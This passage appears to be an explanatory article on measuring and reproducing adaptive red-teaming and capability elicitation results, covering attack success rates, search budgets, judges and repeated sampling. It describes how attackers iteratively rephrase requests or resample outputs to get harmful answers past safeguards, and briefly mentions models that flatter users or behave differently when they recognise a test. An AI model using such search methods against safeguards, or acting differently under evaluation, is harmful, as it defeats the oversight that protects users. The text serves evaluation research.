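# Reproducibility standards for adaptive red-teaming and capability elicitation results

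## How adaptive testing works and why its results are hard to check

In adaptive testing, a person, a model or a program searches for an input or a setup that makes an AI system produce a harmful output or show a hidden ability, and chooses each new attempt based on earlier results. Companies and government institutes use adaptive testing to find out how a model might fail and what it could do if misused. The results are hard for anyone else to check because the tester designs part of the test while running it, and each attempt depends on what happened in the earlier ones.

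Adaptive search is central to red teaming, which means testing an AI system by trying to make it behave in ways its developer does not want, such as giving instructions for a crime or leaking private data. It is also common in capability elicitation, which means adjusting prompts, tools, settings or training to bring out what a model can do after its main training. The UK AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* lists some of the usual techniques, such as prompting the model to break a task into parts, giving it a command line or internet access, generating many answers and keeping the best, and having several copies of the model criticise each other. According to research the institute cites, the gain can match a five- to twentyfold increase in the computing power used for training. The institute also says that current methods are often inconsistent and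 carry over poorly from one model or task to another.

Red teaming and elicitation are hard to separate in practice, because a tester who gets a dangerous answer out of a chatbot learns both that its defences failed and that the model can produce the answer. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University held a workshop on AI testing in December 2024 and reported that people often use the two terms interchangeably (CSET, 2025).

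### The parts of a test

The target is the exact system being tested: the model version, its settings, its system prompt (the standing instructions it receives before any user message) and its safeguards. Safeguards are the refusal training, filters and monitors meant to stop harmful use. The attacker is the person, team, model or program that searches for inputs that defeat the safeguards.

A model usually runs inside a harness, which is the prompts, tools, memory, retries and control code that let it carry out a task. The harness can determine whether the model succeeds. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) describes a model that finishes a long task when the harness tracks its progress and retries failed actions, but never finishes it in a simpler harness. When the attacker is itself a model, it has a harness too.

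The score also depends on the judge, which is the person, program or model that decides whether an output counts as a success. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) describes the process in simple notation. The target L receives a harmful request P and produces a response R = L(P; φ), where φ is the configuration, including the system prompt and the settings that control how randomly the model picks its words. The judge is a function J(R; P) that returns 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. An attacker can reword the request P or change the settings in φ. A change to L, φ or J can change the final score even if the list of requests stays the same.

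That score is the attack success rate, the share of either attack goals or attempts judged to have succeeded, and a report must say which. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that, despite its name, the rate usually counts goals met rather than attacks that worked, and that studies differ in how they combine many attempts into one verdict on a goal. In the literature they reviewed, definitions were often ambiguous, and the published code often left out the calculation.

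### One search from start to finish

Suppose the goal is to get a customer-service chatbot to write a message that would trick someone into giving up a password. The attacker sends an input, perhaps the plain request, and the target refuses. The judge, here a second model with written instructions, returns 0. The attacker also sees the refusal, and its wording may offer clues about whether the model itself declined or a separate filter stepped in, and whether the problem was the subject or only the phrasing. The attacker revises the input in light of the refusal and sends it again.

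By the eleventh attempt, the target has produced a message that looks roughly right, but the important part is vague. If the judge returns 1, the attacker records a success and moves on to another goal. If it returns 0, the search continues until a later attempt succeeds, the allowed attempts run out, or the tester decides to stop.

A second tester would struggle to repeat this, starting with the opening move, which the first attacker chose from experience. Language models normally pick their words partly at random, and a different reply on the third attempt could have led the attacker to try something else entirely. A wrong verdict from the judge changes the score and also misleads an attacker who uses the verdicts as feedback.

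Organisers of red-teaming events have had to deal with the randomness. At DEF CON 2024, a hacker conference, a public contest required participants to show that their inputs were statistically likely to produce bad outputs. In the past, one striking failure might have been enough. CSET (2024) reported that human judges worked through the weekend to assess every submission, because what counted as a failure was still largely a matter of opinion.

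### The contrast with a fixed test suite

A fixed test suite is a set of test items chosen in advance and given unchanged to every model. Scores may still vary a little by chance between runs, but anyone who has the items, settings and scoring rule can run the suite again. METR, an organisation that estimates the length of tasks AI agents can complete, uses a shared suite of this kind. OpenAI notes that when METR enlarged the suite and moved to new testing software, it reported the change and retested models under the new setup. An adaptive search has no list of items to share at the start because it produces its inputs as it runs, and a search against another model would produce different ones.

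Testing software divides the same way. In a survey of 23 red-teaming resources, CSET found both benchmark-style tools, which quickly run a large set of ready-made prompts through a model, and more open frameworks, such as the UK institute's Inspect, which testers use to build their own procedure. The benchmark-style tools are convenient, but they may miss behavior that emerges only over several turns of conversation or against an opponent who changes tactics. The open frameworks can cover those cases, but they leave far more decisions to the tester, and another team would need to know each of those decisions to repeat the test.

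### Where adaptive testing came from

Red teaming started in military war games, which in the United States set "blue teams" against "red teams" playing the enemy. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues, 2026) traces its spread to cybersecurity, where red teams simulate break-ins to find flaws in digital defences, and then to AI. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) defined red teaming as a "structured effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities" and observed that a growing number of AI laboratories had dedicated red teams and that best practices were still at an early stage.

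The insistence on adapting to the target comes more from research on adversarial examples, which are inputs, typically images, altered so that a model misclassifies them. For years researchers published defences that held up against known attacks, and other researchers then broke them. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) describes early work in which Carlini and Wagner evaded ten proposed detection methods. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) examined nine defences from one leading conference and found that seven depended on disrupting the mathematical signal that standard attacks follow, which stopped those attacks without making the model robust. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) called testing against attacks that do not adapt "of very limited utility". Adaptive tests could also fall short. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial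 Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues got past thirteen defences that their designers had tried to test adaptively.

The same thing happened with language models. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) adapted their attacks to each of 12 recent defences. Most of these defences had originally been reported to hold attack success rates near zero, but the adapted attacks raised the rate above 90% for most of the 12.

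This history is a strong reason not to rely on fixed suites alone, but it also shows why adaptive tests are hard to check. Tramèr and colleagues found that no single strategy would have broken all thirteen defences and that each attack needed careful tuning to its target. This tuning makes adaptive tests effective, but it is hard to describe clearly enough for someone else to follow. AI models now do much of the searching, which should make the tests easier to check because a program can be shared, but researchers often don't share it. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026), a study that used AI models as attackers, reports that comparison with earlier adaptive attacks is generally difficult because reproducible implementations are lacking.

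### "35% attack success"

An invented case shows what is at stake in the details. An evaluator tests a model on 20 harmful goals, allows up to 50 attempts at each, and reports "35% attack success". The figure looks precise, but a careful reader would still have to ask:

- Is it 35% of the goals, which would be 7 out of 20, or 35% of the attempts, which could be as many as 350 out of 1,000?
- What was an attempt? It might be one message, a whole conversation, or the same message sent again in the hope of a luckier reply.
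- Did the attacker stop at the first success on each goal? Did the evaluator fix the limit of 50 before seeing any results?
- Who or what was the attacker, with how much skill, which tools and how much knowledge of the safeguards?
- Which version of the model was it, with which system prompt and filters switched on?
- Who judged the outputs, by what rule, and how often would another judge have disagreed?
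- Where did the 20 goals come from, and would everyone agree that they are harmful?
- If the evaluator ran the whole search again next week, would the figure come out near 35%, and would the same goals fall?

The question about the goals matters because some requests in a test set may be harmless. Chouldechova and colleagues went through a published set of 160 supposedly harmful requests and found that one asked for tips on using adult dating apps. A model that answers such a request raises the attack success rate without having done anything wrong.

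If another evaluator reports 20% for a rival model, the rival may be safer, or its evaluator may have used a weaker attacker, a stricter judge or an easier set of goals. The two percentages are not enough to tell which. Batalis (2026), in *What Did We Actually Measure?*, recommends treating every AI safety evaluation as a laboratory experiment and asking what the testers measured and what claims that supports. Answering those questions takes more than the headline number. A summary statistic compresses the variation between individual prompts and responses, as CSET notes, while a full log of the session preserves it.

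### Why it matters whether others can check

Developers and regulators use capability evaluations to decide whether a system is safe to deploy, according to *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025). *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a research agenda from an international meeting, says that risk assessments determine whether companies can release systems that cost billions of dollars. Outsiders see only part of the evidence. According to *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026), frontier laboratories have staff and external specialists attack a model before release, then summarise the findings in a system card, the safety and testing report published with the model.

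Differences between tests can mislead decisions about safeguards just as easily. Suppose the developer in the invented case adds a new filter, orders a second round of testing and sees the rate drop from 35% to 10%. The filter may have caused the drop, but so could a change in the test, such as using a less experienced attacker or allowing 20 attempts per goal instead of 50. The developer would then be relying on a weaker search when it released the model.

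Red teaming can prove that a weakness exists but cannot guarantee that none does, according to CSET, so its results are a snapshot of possible outcomes under specific conditions. If the 35% in the invented case refers to goals, the seven successes demonstrate seven weaknesses, provided the judge scored them correctly. For the other thirteen goals, the results show only that this attacker did not succeed in 50 attempts. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* likewise says that the worst behaviour testers find in an evaluation is typically a lower bound on the worst the model could do, and that current tests are not enough to rule out a given harmful capability. Its example is from April 2025, when OpenAI's evaluations reportedly missed how excessively GPT-4o flattered and agreed with people, to the point of affirming unhealthy behaviour in some users, including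 self-harm.

A reader can therefore accept a reported success on fairly little evidence, often just the input, the output and the identity of the target. Judging a reported failure to find anything takes a much fuller record, because the result is only as good as the search behind it. Few testers have an agreed format for such a record. NIST, the US standards institute, said in its early 2026 call for comments, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, that consistent practices for reproducible AI evaluation were "only beginning to emerge", even though the document was about benchmarks, which are the easier case. Ji and Shea-Blymyer, in *Improving AI Red-Teaming by Systematizing Red-Teaming Reports*, interviewed 17 practitioners and found that reporting was inconsistent. The practitioners did agree that a report needs four things: the threat model (who might attack the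 system, how, and with what effect), the details of the method, the harms found in testing, and information that helps someone fix them.

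## What it means to reproduce a search result

Replays, reruns and replications are three ways to check a finding from an adaptive search. A replay resends an input from the original search to the same target. A rerun repeats the whole search using the recorded procedure. In a replication, an independent team tests whether its own search leads to the same conclusion.

Suppose the customer-service chatbot's eleventh reply really was a password-stealing message. To replay it, the checker sends the eleventh input to the same chatbot, along with the earlier messages if they belonged to the same conversation, and reads the reply. If the message comes back, the chatbot can produce it from that input. A hundred replays would give a rough idea of how often this happens, but they would not show how hard the input was to find or whether many other inputs also work.

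To learn how hard a result was to find, the checker has to rerun the search from the first message, with the same attacker, harness, attempt limit and judge. Each rerun will probably take a different route, but several reruns show how often the procedure succeeds and how many attempts it needs. Reruns also repeat every fault in the procedure, so a judge that accepts vague messages will accept them each time. A replication can expose such a fault because the second team uses its own tools and judge. When a replication fails, though, it is hard to tell whether the original result was wrong or the second team was worse at searching.

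### The same words in other sciences

Scientists disagree about what "repeatability", "reproducibility" and "replicability" mean. Barba (2018) found that some fields don't distinguish between "reproduce" and "replicate", while different groups use the terms "in utter contradiction with each other".

In 2020, the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society in computer science, swapped its definitions of "reproduce" and "replicate". ACM awards badges to papers whose results others have confirmed. Its *Artifact Review and Badging* defines "repeatability" as a team's ability to reliably obtain its own result again. Under ACM's *New Changes to Badging Terminology* (2020), a different team reproduces a result if it uses the original authors' code and data, and replicates it if it develops everything independently.

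The US National Academies' *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019) defines reproducing a result as getting it again from the same data, code and conditions, and replicating it as collecting new data to answer the same question. Under these definitions, the original laboratory can replicate its own work.

A rerun of an adaptive search fits these schemes awkwardly. ACM calls it repeatability if the original team does it and reproducibility if another team does it with the original attack program. The National Academies would call it a replication in either case, because the search generates new data. A replay is closest to what measurement scientists call repeatability, where the same operator measures the same thing again with the same equipment soon afterwards.

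Researchers who work with AI models have had the same problem. *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance* (2025) reports an attempt to repeat software-engineering studies that used commercial models. The attempt fitted neither of ACM's definitions, partly because the models had changed and the published materials were imperfect. Wei, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models*, treat reproducibility as a property of a single finding and score it alongside severity, breadth and novelty, which is closer to a replay. Paskov, Berglund and colleagues (2024), in *GPAI Evaluations Standards Taskforce*, follow the National Academies' definition but concede that it may not apply to every type of evaluation. When a step involves chance and can't be repeated exactly, they ask evaluators to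 release its output, which would let another team at least redo the scoring and the arithmetic.

The schemes also differ on how closely two results must match. The National Academies expect near bitwise agreement in many cases of reproducibility but treat replication as a matter of degree. ACM asks for agreement within a tolerance that leaves a paper's main claims unchanged. According to *SoK* (2025), a study of attacks and defences, testers can replay a language model result exactly if they run the model locally and fix the seeds, settings, hardware and software. A result from a model on a company's servers is tied to the date of the test, and anyone checking it later often has to trust that the model is still the same.

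### Four claims and the check each one needs

A search can support a claim that a behaviour exists, that it occurs at a certain rate, that a capability reaches at least a certain level, or that one system or method beats another. Each type of claim needs a different check and a different minimum record.

| Claim | Check that tests it | Least sufficient record |
|---|---|---|
| The behaviour exists | Replay | Exact input, with any earlier conversation and files; full output; target and date; rule for success; number of replays and how many worked |
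| It occurs at a certain rate | Many replays for one input; reruns for a whole search | The same details for every attempt, failures included; source of the goals; attacker, harness and judge; attempt limit and stopping rule; exact counts |
| A capability reaches at least a certain level | Rerun of the harness on the same tasks | Tasks and scoring rule; target, harness, tools and budget; any human help; transcripts and scores of all runs |
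| One system or method beats another | Matched reruns of both sides, then replication | A full rate record for each side; evidence that goals, effort and success rules are comparable; judge's error rate on each side |

Reproducing even an existence claim requires more than the model's name. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* separates a system's identity (its name, version and whether it has been fine-tuned) from its operating context. The context includes the settings, the tools, the limit on tokens or queries, and whether the tester used a raw API or a finished assistant. An input that works through the raw API may fail in the assistant, so a checker who doesn't know which one the tester used could wrongly reject the finding.

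Rates require exact counts in a stated unit. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) examines a case from Anthropic's model card for Claude 2. Four of 328 prompts drew a response scored as more harmful than a standard refusal. This gives a usable estimate of the rate per prompt, with a 95% interval from 0.33% to 3.09%. But the model had responded to every prompt five times, and the card does not give the number of harmful responses among the 1,640. The rate per response is the one that matters to users, since they receive individual responses, and readers cannot calculate it from the card. In a preliminary review of nine public documents from frontier laboratories, Kaur found only one result with an exact numerator and denominator for a harm rate.

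A capability claim is a claim that a model can reach at least a certain level of performance. A second team's failure with a weaker harness therefore doesn't refute it, while a stronger harness may raise the known level. A fault in the original success can invalidate the claim, for example if the scoring program accepted a wrong answer or a person helped more than was reported. A checker can find such faults only in the transcript. Replaying the opening instruction has limited use because the model makes its own choices at every step of a long task, so the replay is a new run.

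Kaur quantifies the asymmetry between successes and failures. Let ε be the probability that a test shows a success when the model lacks the capability. A reproduced success then multiplies the odds that the model is capable by 1/ε, so a 5% false-positive rate makes them 20 times higher. A run of failures barely changes the odds if even a capable model would rarely show the behaviour.

### What a success rate estimates

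Comparisons are the most demanding of the four claims. Chouldechova and colleagues built a framework for them from measurement theory, which social scientists use to connect numbers with abstract concepts. The framework starts with the estimand, the true quantity that a reported number is supposed to estimate.

To define the estimand, the tester writes down a threat model M = (s, D, C):

- s is the success criteria. It returns 1 if a response really is undesirable and 0 if it is not, as a perfect expert would rule.
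- D is the distribution of goals, meaning the whole population of harmful requests that the test should represent.
- C is the conditions, including the attacker's resources, information and constraints.

For a single unmodified request P, drawn from D, the estimand is α = Pr[s(L(P); P) = 1], the probability that the target's response L(P) meets the success criteria. Testers don't observe α directly, so they estimate it with an attack success rate, using a limited list of goals in place of D and a fallible judge J in place of s.

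If the 35% in the invented case is a percentage of goals, it estimates the probability that this attacker would succeed on a goal of that kind within 50 attempts. A limit of 20 attempts would change the quantity being estimated, even if the model stayed the same.

Chouldechova and colleagues say two success rates are comparable if they meet two requirements. Conceptual coherence means the two estimands are worth comparing for the claim at hand. Measurement validity means each success rate measures its estimand.

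A medical trial illustrates coherence. After three years, 65% of patients on a new treatment are alive, against 40% on standard care. Those figures describe the patients in the trial. The claim that the treatment would help other patients is an inference, and calling it "superior" is also an evaluation, because side effects and cost may matter. Suppose the researchers had instead counted survivors after two years on the new treatment and after three years on standard care. Including more patients would make both figures more precise, but the comparison would still be invalid because the follow-up periods differ.

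Chouldechova and colleagues find unfair comparisons in published red teaming, where one method gets credit for the best of several hundred responses and its rival for a single one. Comparisons between types of harm can also be misleading. A model may appear weaker on hate speech than on adult content only because the two sets of requests differed in difficulty, which evaluators rarely calibrate.

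Validity can fail even when the estimands match, for instance if the judge makes more mistakes on one model's answers than on the other's. Reruns show how much a number varies by chance, but they don't reveal a bias in the judge or the list of goals, because that bias recurs in every run. Detecting it requires a check from outside the procedure, such as having experts relabel a sample of the outputs or replicating the result with a different judge.

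Using an identical procedure therefore doesn't guarantee a fair comparison. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, evaluators run an old benchmark on a new version of a system, unaware that its developers included the benchmark in the training data. The new score then doesn't mean the same thing as the old one. Conversely, a study of toxic speech in Canada needs different procedures in English and French, under one shared definition. In adaptive testing, an attacker can likewise send completely different inputs to two models and still produce comparable rates, if the success criteria, goals and conditions match.

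The distribution of goals, D, is probably the hardest part to get right. Ideally it would reflect what real attackers ask for, but Kaur knows of no large public collection of real adversarial traffic. In practice, D often reflects whatever the person who wrote the list of goals had in mind, and a rate estimated from that list supports claims about requests like those on it.

### Hard cases

If an input works once in 1,000 replays, the existence claim holds as long as the log is sound and the output really is harmful, because the target did produce it. Karl Popper's line that "non-reproducible single occurrences are of no significance to science", which Pellizzari, Lohr and colleagues (2017) quote at the start of a primer on reproducible research, is too strict for this case. Another team could easily miss the output. At a true rate of 1 in 1,000, a team that sends the input 1,000 times has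 a 37% chance of never seeing it, and by Kaur's calculation it would need about 3,000 tries to bring that chance below 5%.

A claim about the rate is weaker, since one success in 1,000 fits any true rate from about 1 in 40,000 to 1 in 180 (a 95% interval). A person should also read the output, because a judge that wrongly flags one reply in 1,000 would give the same count. Even a rare success can matter, because at a rate of 1 in 1,000, a service that received a million such requests would send about a thousand harmful replies.

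**A search can find different weaknesses each time it is run.** Noumi, Nowshin and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Security*, saw this in their own product, which uses language models to look for security holes in software. Two customers complained that repeated scans of unchanged code gave different numbers of findings. The cause was ordinary randomness in the models' choices. If a run involves L choices, and each has at most a probability κ of coming out the same way again, the probability that two runs agree throughout is at most κ^L. With κ = 0.99 and L = 200, that is at most about 13%.

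Noumi and colleagues therefore gave up on identical runs and proposed measuring overlap, which is the number of findings common to both runs divided by the number that appear in either. If one run finds six weaknesses and another finds five, with two in common, the overlap is 2/9, or 22%. They also proposed keeping a complete transcript for exact replay and telling customers which kind of reproducibility the product offers.

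When repeated searches find mostly different weaknesses, each weakness can still pass a replay. But no single run can be said to have listed all the target's weaknesses, and the low overlap suggests that many remain. The success rate may still be measurable. *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* (2026) ran AI attackers 400 times against one vulnerable system. One attacker, GPT-4o-mini, took 98 different paths in 100 runs and fully exploited the system in 56% of those runs. A single run would have shown neither the variety of paths nor the success rate.

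When a skilled tester finds a weakness but cannot explain how they found it, others can still replay the finding. They cannot properly rerun the search, because part of the procedure is in the tester's head, and even a complete log records only what the tester did, not why. A replication is still possible, since another expert can start from scratch.

To support a claim about rates, the evaluator has to treat the testers as part of the procedure. The record would describe their experience, instructions, tools and hours, and several comparable testers would work separately. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that a red team's make-up and instructions can significantly influence what it finds, so a rate reported without them would be hard to interpret. Under Kaur's counting rule, an expert who sends a hundred messages, choosing each in light of the last, has run one trial.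 A second trial begins when a different person, or a program with a different seed, starts again with no information from the first.

### Is one verified example enough?

A tester might object that red teaming needs none of this. The argument goes:

1. Red teaming is meant to find out whether an attacker can make a target misbehave.
2. One verified example of misbehaviour settles the matter.
3. Verifying an example takes only the input, the output and the target. It makes no difference how the tester found the input.
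4. Therefore red teaming does not need to be reproducible.

The second premise is true as long as the judge assessed the example correctly. The third is right about the search, but verifying an example usually involves a replay, which is itself a form of reproduction. So the argument supports only the narrower conclusion that existence claims need no rerun or replication.

Chouldechova and colleagues explicitly allow red teaming to serve as an "existence proof", which finds valuable examples without trying to count anything. A developer that wants a list of faults to repair can work this way. Insisting on a scripted procedure might lose it the experts who work by intuition.

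The first premise is flawed because people also use red teaming to estimate rates, compare systems and show that a model is safe.

When a claim is about a rate, one example proves only that the rate is above zero, and it can even be evidence of safety. Kaur compares two hypotheses, that a model gives harmful answers to 1% of prompts and that it does so for 0.5%. On a benchmark of 520 prompts, we would expect about five harmful answers under the first and two or three under the second. If testers see exactly one, the odds shift towards the safer hypothesis by a factor of about seven. For rarer harms, a single failure does count against the model. With hypotheses of 0.1% and 0.05%, it is 1.7 times as much evidence against the model as a clean result is in its favour.

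Verified examples from two models show that both can fail, but a longer list for one model may only mean that more people tested it.

The argument fails completely when testers report that they found nothing, because there is no example to verify. Kaur describes the quality of such a search with two probabilities: q₁, the chance that it succeeds against a model with an unacceptable risk, and q₀, the chance that it succeeds against a model with an acceptable risk. Finding nothing multiplies the odds that the model's risk is unacceptable by (1 − q₁)/(1 − q₀).

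In Kaur's illustration, a search with q₁ = 0.9 and q₀ = 0.1 cuts those odds to a ninth when it finds nothing. If q₀ is 0.85, so that the search breaks nearly every model, finding nothing only cuts them to two-thirds. Readers cannot distinguish these two searches by attack success rate alone.

Estimating q₁ requires a repeatable search procedure, because it means running the same search on a reference model known to have the weakness. Kaur says that laboratories routinely build such reference models but almost never report how often their searches succeed on them. Even when they do, the reported success rate will overstate how strongly an empty search suggests that the weakness is absent if the target recognises that it is being tested and behaves differently.

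## Search budgets and how attempts are counted

An attack that fails 99 times out of 100 will usually work at least once in 100 tries. A success rate therefore means little without the search budget, which is the limit on the attempts, tokens, compute, working hours or money a search may use. Tokens are the words and word fragments that a model reads and writes.

### From one attempt to many

Let p be the probability that a single attempt at a goal succeeds, so that it fails with probability 1 − p. If the attempts are independent, meaning that the outcome of one has no effect on the others, the probability that k attempts all fail is 1 − p multiplied by itself k times. The probability of at least one success is therefore:

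1 − (1 − p)^k

If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of success, 100 attempts give a 63% chance of at least one success, and 392 attempts give a 98% chance. In a US government experiment on hijacking AI agents, repeating attempts raised the success rate from 57% to 80%.

A tester doesn't know p and has to work from a log. Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, give the standard estimate for a tester who made b attempts at a goal and succeeded s times:

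1 − C(b − s, k) / C(b, k)

C(b, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts out of b, so the formula gives the share of those choices that include at least one success. If one attempt in 50 succeeded, the estimate for a budget of 20 attempts is 40%, because a random choice of 20 has a 20-in-50 chance of including the successful one. An evaluator who made 50 attempts at every goal and logged them all can restate the result at 20 attempts and compare it with another evaluator's 20-attempt result. Estimating the result at 500 attempts would require a forecast.

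Both formulas apply only to independent attempts. Kazdan and colleagues explicitly exclude methods in which one attempt depends on the last, and adaptive search is such a method. For an adaptive search, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − p_k), where p_i is the chance that attempt i succeeds if all earlier attempts have failed. These chances may rise as the attacker learns what the target refuses, or fall as the attacker runs out of ideas. Estimating them requires running the search several times, because a single run gives only one outcome per step.

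### Why the average is not enough

Most tests cover a list of goals, and some goals are much easier than others. The success rate after many attempts therefore can't be calculated from the average p, where p is the chance that one attempt at a goal succeeds. Suppose the average p is 2% and each goal gets 100 attempts. If every goal has p = 2%, about 87% of the goals are achieved at least once. If half the goals have p = 4% and the other half are impossible, about 49% are. If 2% of the goals always succeed and the rest never do, the figure is 2%, and more attempts don't raise it.

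The correct procedure is to apply the formula to each goal separately and then average the results. *Right, Wrong, or Unfinished* (2026) points out that putting the average p into the formula can overstate success when goals differ. This happens because extra attempts have diminishing returns. They add little for a goal that almost always succeeds, so its high p raises the average p without raising the average of the separate results much.

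The invented result from the start of this subject, 7 goals out of 20 within 50 attempts, is consistent with very different targets. If all 20 goals are equally hard, with a chance of success p of a little under 1% per attempt, the expected rate would be 16% after 20 attempts and 99% after 500. If seven goals are easy and thirteen are impossible, the rate would be 35% at any budget. A developer deciding on a release would want to know which case applies, and could probably tell from the log of individual attempts.

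An experiment by Chouldechova and colleagues shows how much the spread across prompts matters. They varied the temperature of Llama 2, a model Meta released in 2023. Temperature is a setting that controls how random a model's word choices are. The average success rate for a single response stayed near 20% at all but the highest temperatures, but the share of prompts with at least one success in 49 responses rose with temperature. At higher temperatures many prompts became less likely to succeed, but more of them moved from almost no chance of success to a small chance, which becomes considerable over 49 tries.

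The ranking of attack methods can also depend on the number of attempts, so results for a single budget can hide a reversal. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, tested attack methods on GPT-4.1-mini with 159 harmful requests. A method that makes random changes to the prompt did worse on the first attempt than a trained attacker model, but had overtaken it by 15 attempts. At 1,000 attempts, the random method had succeeded on 93% of the requests and the trained attacker on 75%.

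### 392 samples against one

The clearest case of a counting error comes from a study by Huang and colleagues, which Chouldechova and colleagues critiqued in detail. Huang and colleagues reported an attack success rate of 0.89 against a version of Llama 2 for their method, generation exploitation, compared with 0.31 for GCG, an established method. They concluded that their method was more effective.

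The two methods had very different budgets. Generation exploitation keeps the prompt fixed and varies the target's generation settings. Huang and colleagues tried 49 settings and drew eight responses under each, for a total of 392 responses per prompt. A scoring model then picked the most promising response, and the judge evaluated only that one. GCG alters the prompt through an automated search. They ran the search for 500 steps on each prompt and drew one response to the final version.

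In effect, the 0.89 for generation exploitation estimates how often at least one of 392 responses succeeds, while the 0.31 for GCG estimates how often a single response succeeds. By the formula, a prompt with only a 1% chance per response would count as a success 98% of the time for generation exploitation and 1% of the time for GCG. Chouldechova and colleagues found that replacing the judge with a scorer at the selection stage lowered the rate only modestly. They suggest that a fairer test would take 392 of the 500 altered prompts GCG produced along the way and count a success if any of them worked.

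The published figures are not enough to tell whether GCG is the better method. Attempts may also be the wrong unit, since "one response" leaves out the 500 steps of computation that went into the prompt.

Chouldechova and colleagues then measured how much an attacker gains by repeating a request. They returned to the 160 requests, some of which they had found harmless, from a study that compared 17 attack methods. They sent each request unaltered to a small Llama 2 model 50 times at a high temperature, and 83% of the requests produced at least one response that counted as a success. The original study had reported a 31% success rate for the unaltered requests with one response each. Its best attack method had reached 88% with about 50 tries, and most of the others had stayed below 60%.

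The 83% and the 88% come from different judges, so the five-point gap is not reliable. The result still counts against the attack methods, because many of them did worse than repeating the plain request a similar number of times. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend that anyone who credits a new attack with the best of k responses show that it beats k responses to the plain request.

Llama 2 is now a very old model, and its success rates are no guide to current models, but the counting error can occur with any target whose outputs vary. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sent 313 plain harmful requests to five somewhat newer open models. Llama 3.1 8B answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully when it gave only its most likely response, but it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them when sampled 10,000 times per request.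 The figure for Olmo 3 7B rose from 0.3% to 18%. Two of the models also swapped places in the safety ranking after about 1,000 responses.

Judge errors also add up at budgets this large. If a judge wrongly flags one harmless response in 10,000, it would mark 63% of requests as failures after 10,000 responses to each, even if every response were harmless.

### What each unit of budget hides

Counting attempts is natural for short exchanges with a chatbot. When a model works on a task for hours, testers usually cap turns, tokens, time or spending, though each of these measures only part of the effort.

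| Unit | What it can hide |
|---|---|
| Attempts | Whether an attempt is one message, a conversation or a long run with many answers; the work that went into preparing it |
| Turns | How much the model reads, writes and reasons in each turn |
| Tokens | The size and price of the model; whether the count covers input as well as output; tokens that a separate attacker or judge used |
| Compute | Human work; for closed models, outsiders seldom know the figure |
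| Wall-clock time | The speed of the hardware and the number of copies running at once |
| Expert hours | The experts' skill, their preparation and the tools they brought |
| Money | Price changes, discounts and unpaid labour |

The first row causes trouble even in careful work. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) let models submit up to 999 answers in a single run. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, the later answers added 9 percentage points to the first answer's score, or 25 points when the harness also told the model whether each answer was right. A reader who took "one run" to mean "one answer" would badly misjudge the result. The feedback also matters because outside a test there may be nobody to confirm that an answer is correct.

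Budgets can be converted between units, but only roughly. To compare their token budgets with published tests that had used other limits, McFadyen and colleagues looked up how many tokens their own models had used by the point where each published limit would have stopped them. A cap of 250 turns on one software benchmark came to about 16 million tokens, and a limit of 3.3 hours on another came to about 7.3 million. Those rates depend on the models, the harness and the tasks, so another team can't assume they apply to its own tests.

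Runs under the same turn limit can differ widely in cost. In *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* (March 2026), the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the security company Irregular describe a joint study of hacking tasks. Irregular limited each run to 1,000 turns. The average run cost less than a dollar on the easier tasks, up to $20 on most of the others, and close to $100 on a few of the hardest.

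The best unit for measuring a search budget depends on the claim. Total tokens often work for comparing two models, provided the report states clearly what the count includes. Expert hours are more informative for judging how much weight to give a human red team's failure to find anything. Logging several units at once takes little effort and lets later readers choose among them.

### Expected cost per success

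Irregular proposes measuring the cost per success, which is the cost of all attempts, including failures, divided by the number of successes. If one attempt costs c and succeeds with probability p, the expected cost per success is c/p. At AISI's limit of 50 million tokens, the average run cost around $10, so if 5% of such runs succeeded, each success would cost about $200 on average. OpenAI recommends reporting the cost per success because a low success rate can still be a practical threat if the attacker can afford repeated attempts.

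The figure depends on where the tester cuts off each run. With invented numbers, suppose that:

- a cap of 10 million tokens gives an average cost of $2 and a success rate of 2%, or $100 per success;
- a cap of 50 million gives $10 and 20%, or $50 per success;
- a cap of 100 million gives $20 and 25%, or $80 per success.

A short cap wastes money on runs that end just before they would have succeeded, while a long cap wastes it on runs that continue after the model has made a fatal mistake or taken a hopeless path. In their own data on difficult tasks, AISI and Irregular found that a cap between these extremes wasted the least money, and they suggest that evaluators look for that point when choosing a budget.

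Like other averages, cost per success can hide large differences between goals. If 2 goals in 100 always succeed at $10 an attempt and the rest never do, one attempt at each goal costs $1,000 and yields two successes, or $500 each. But an attacker who wants one of the two easy goals pays only $10, and no amount of spending achieves the others. The measure is therefore most useful for single goals or groups of similar ones. When a test has no successes, it gives no estimate of cost per success, and the tester can report only the amount spent.

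### Token budgets in cyber tests

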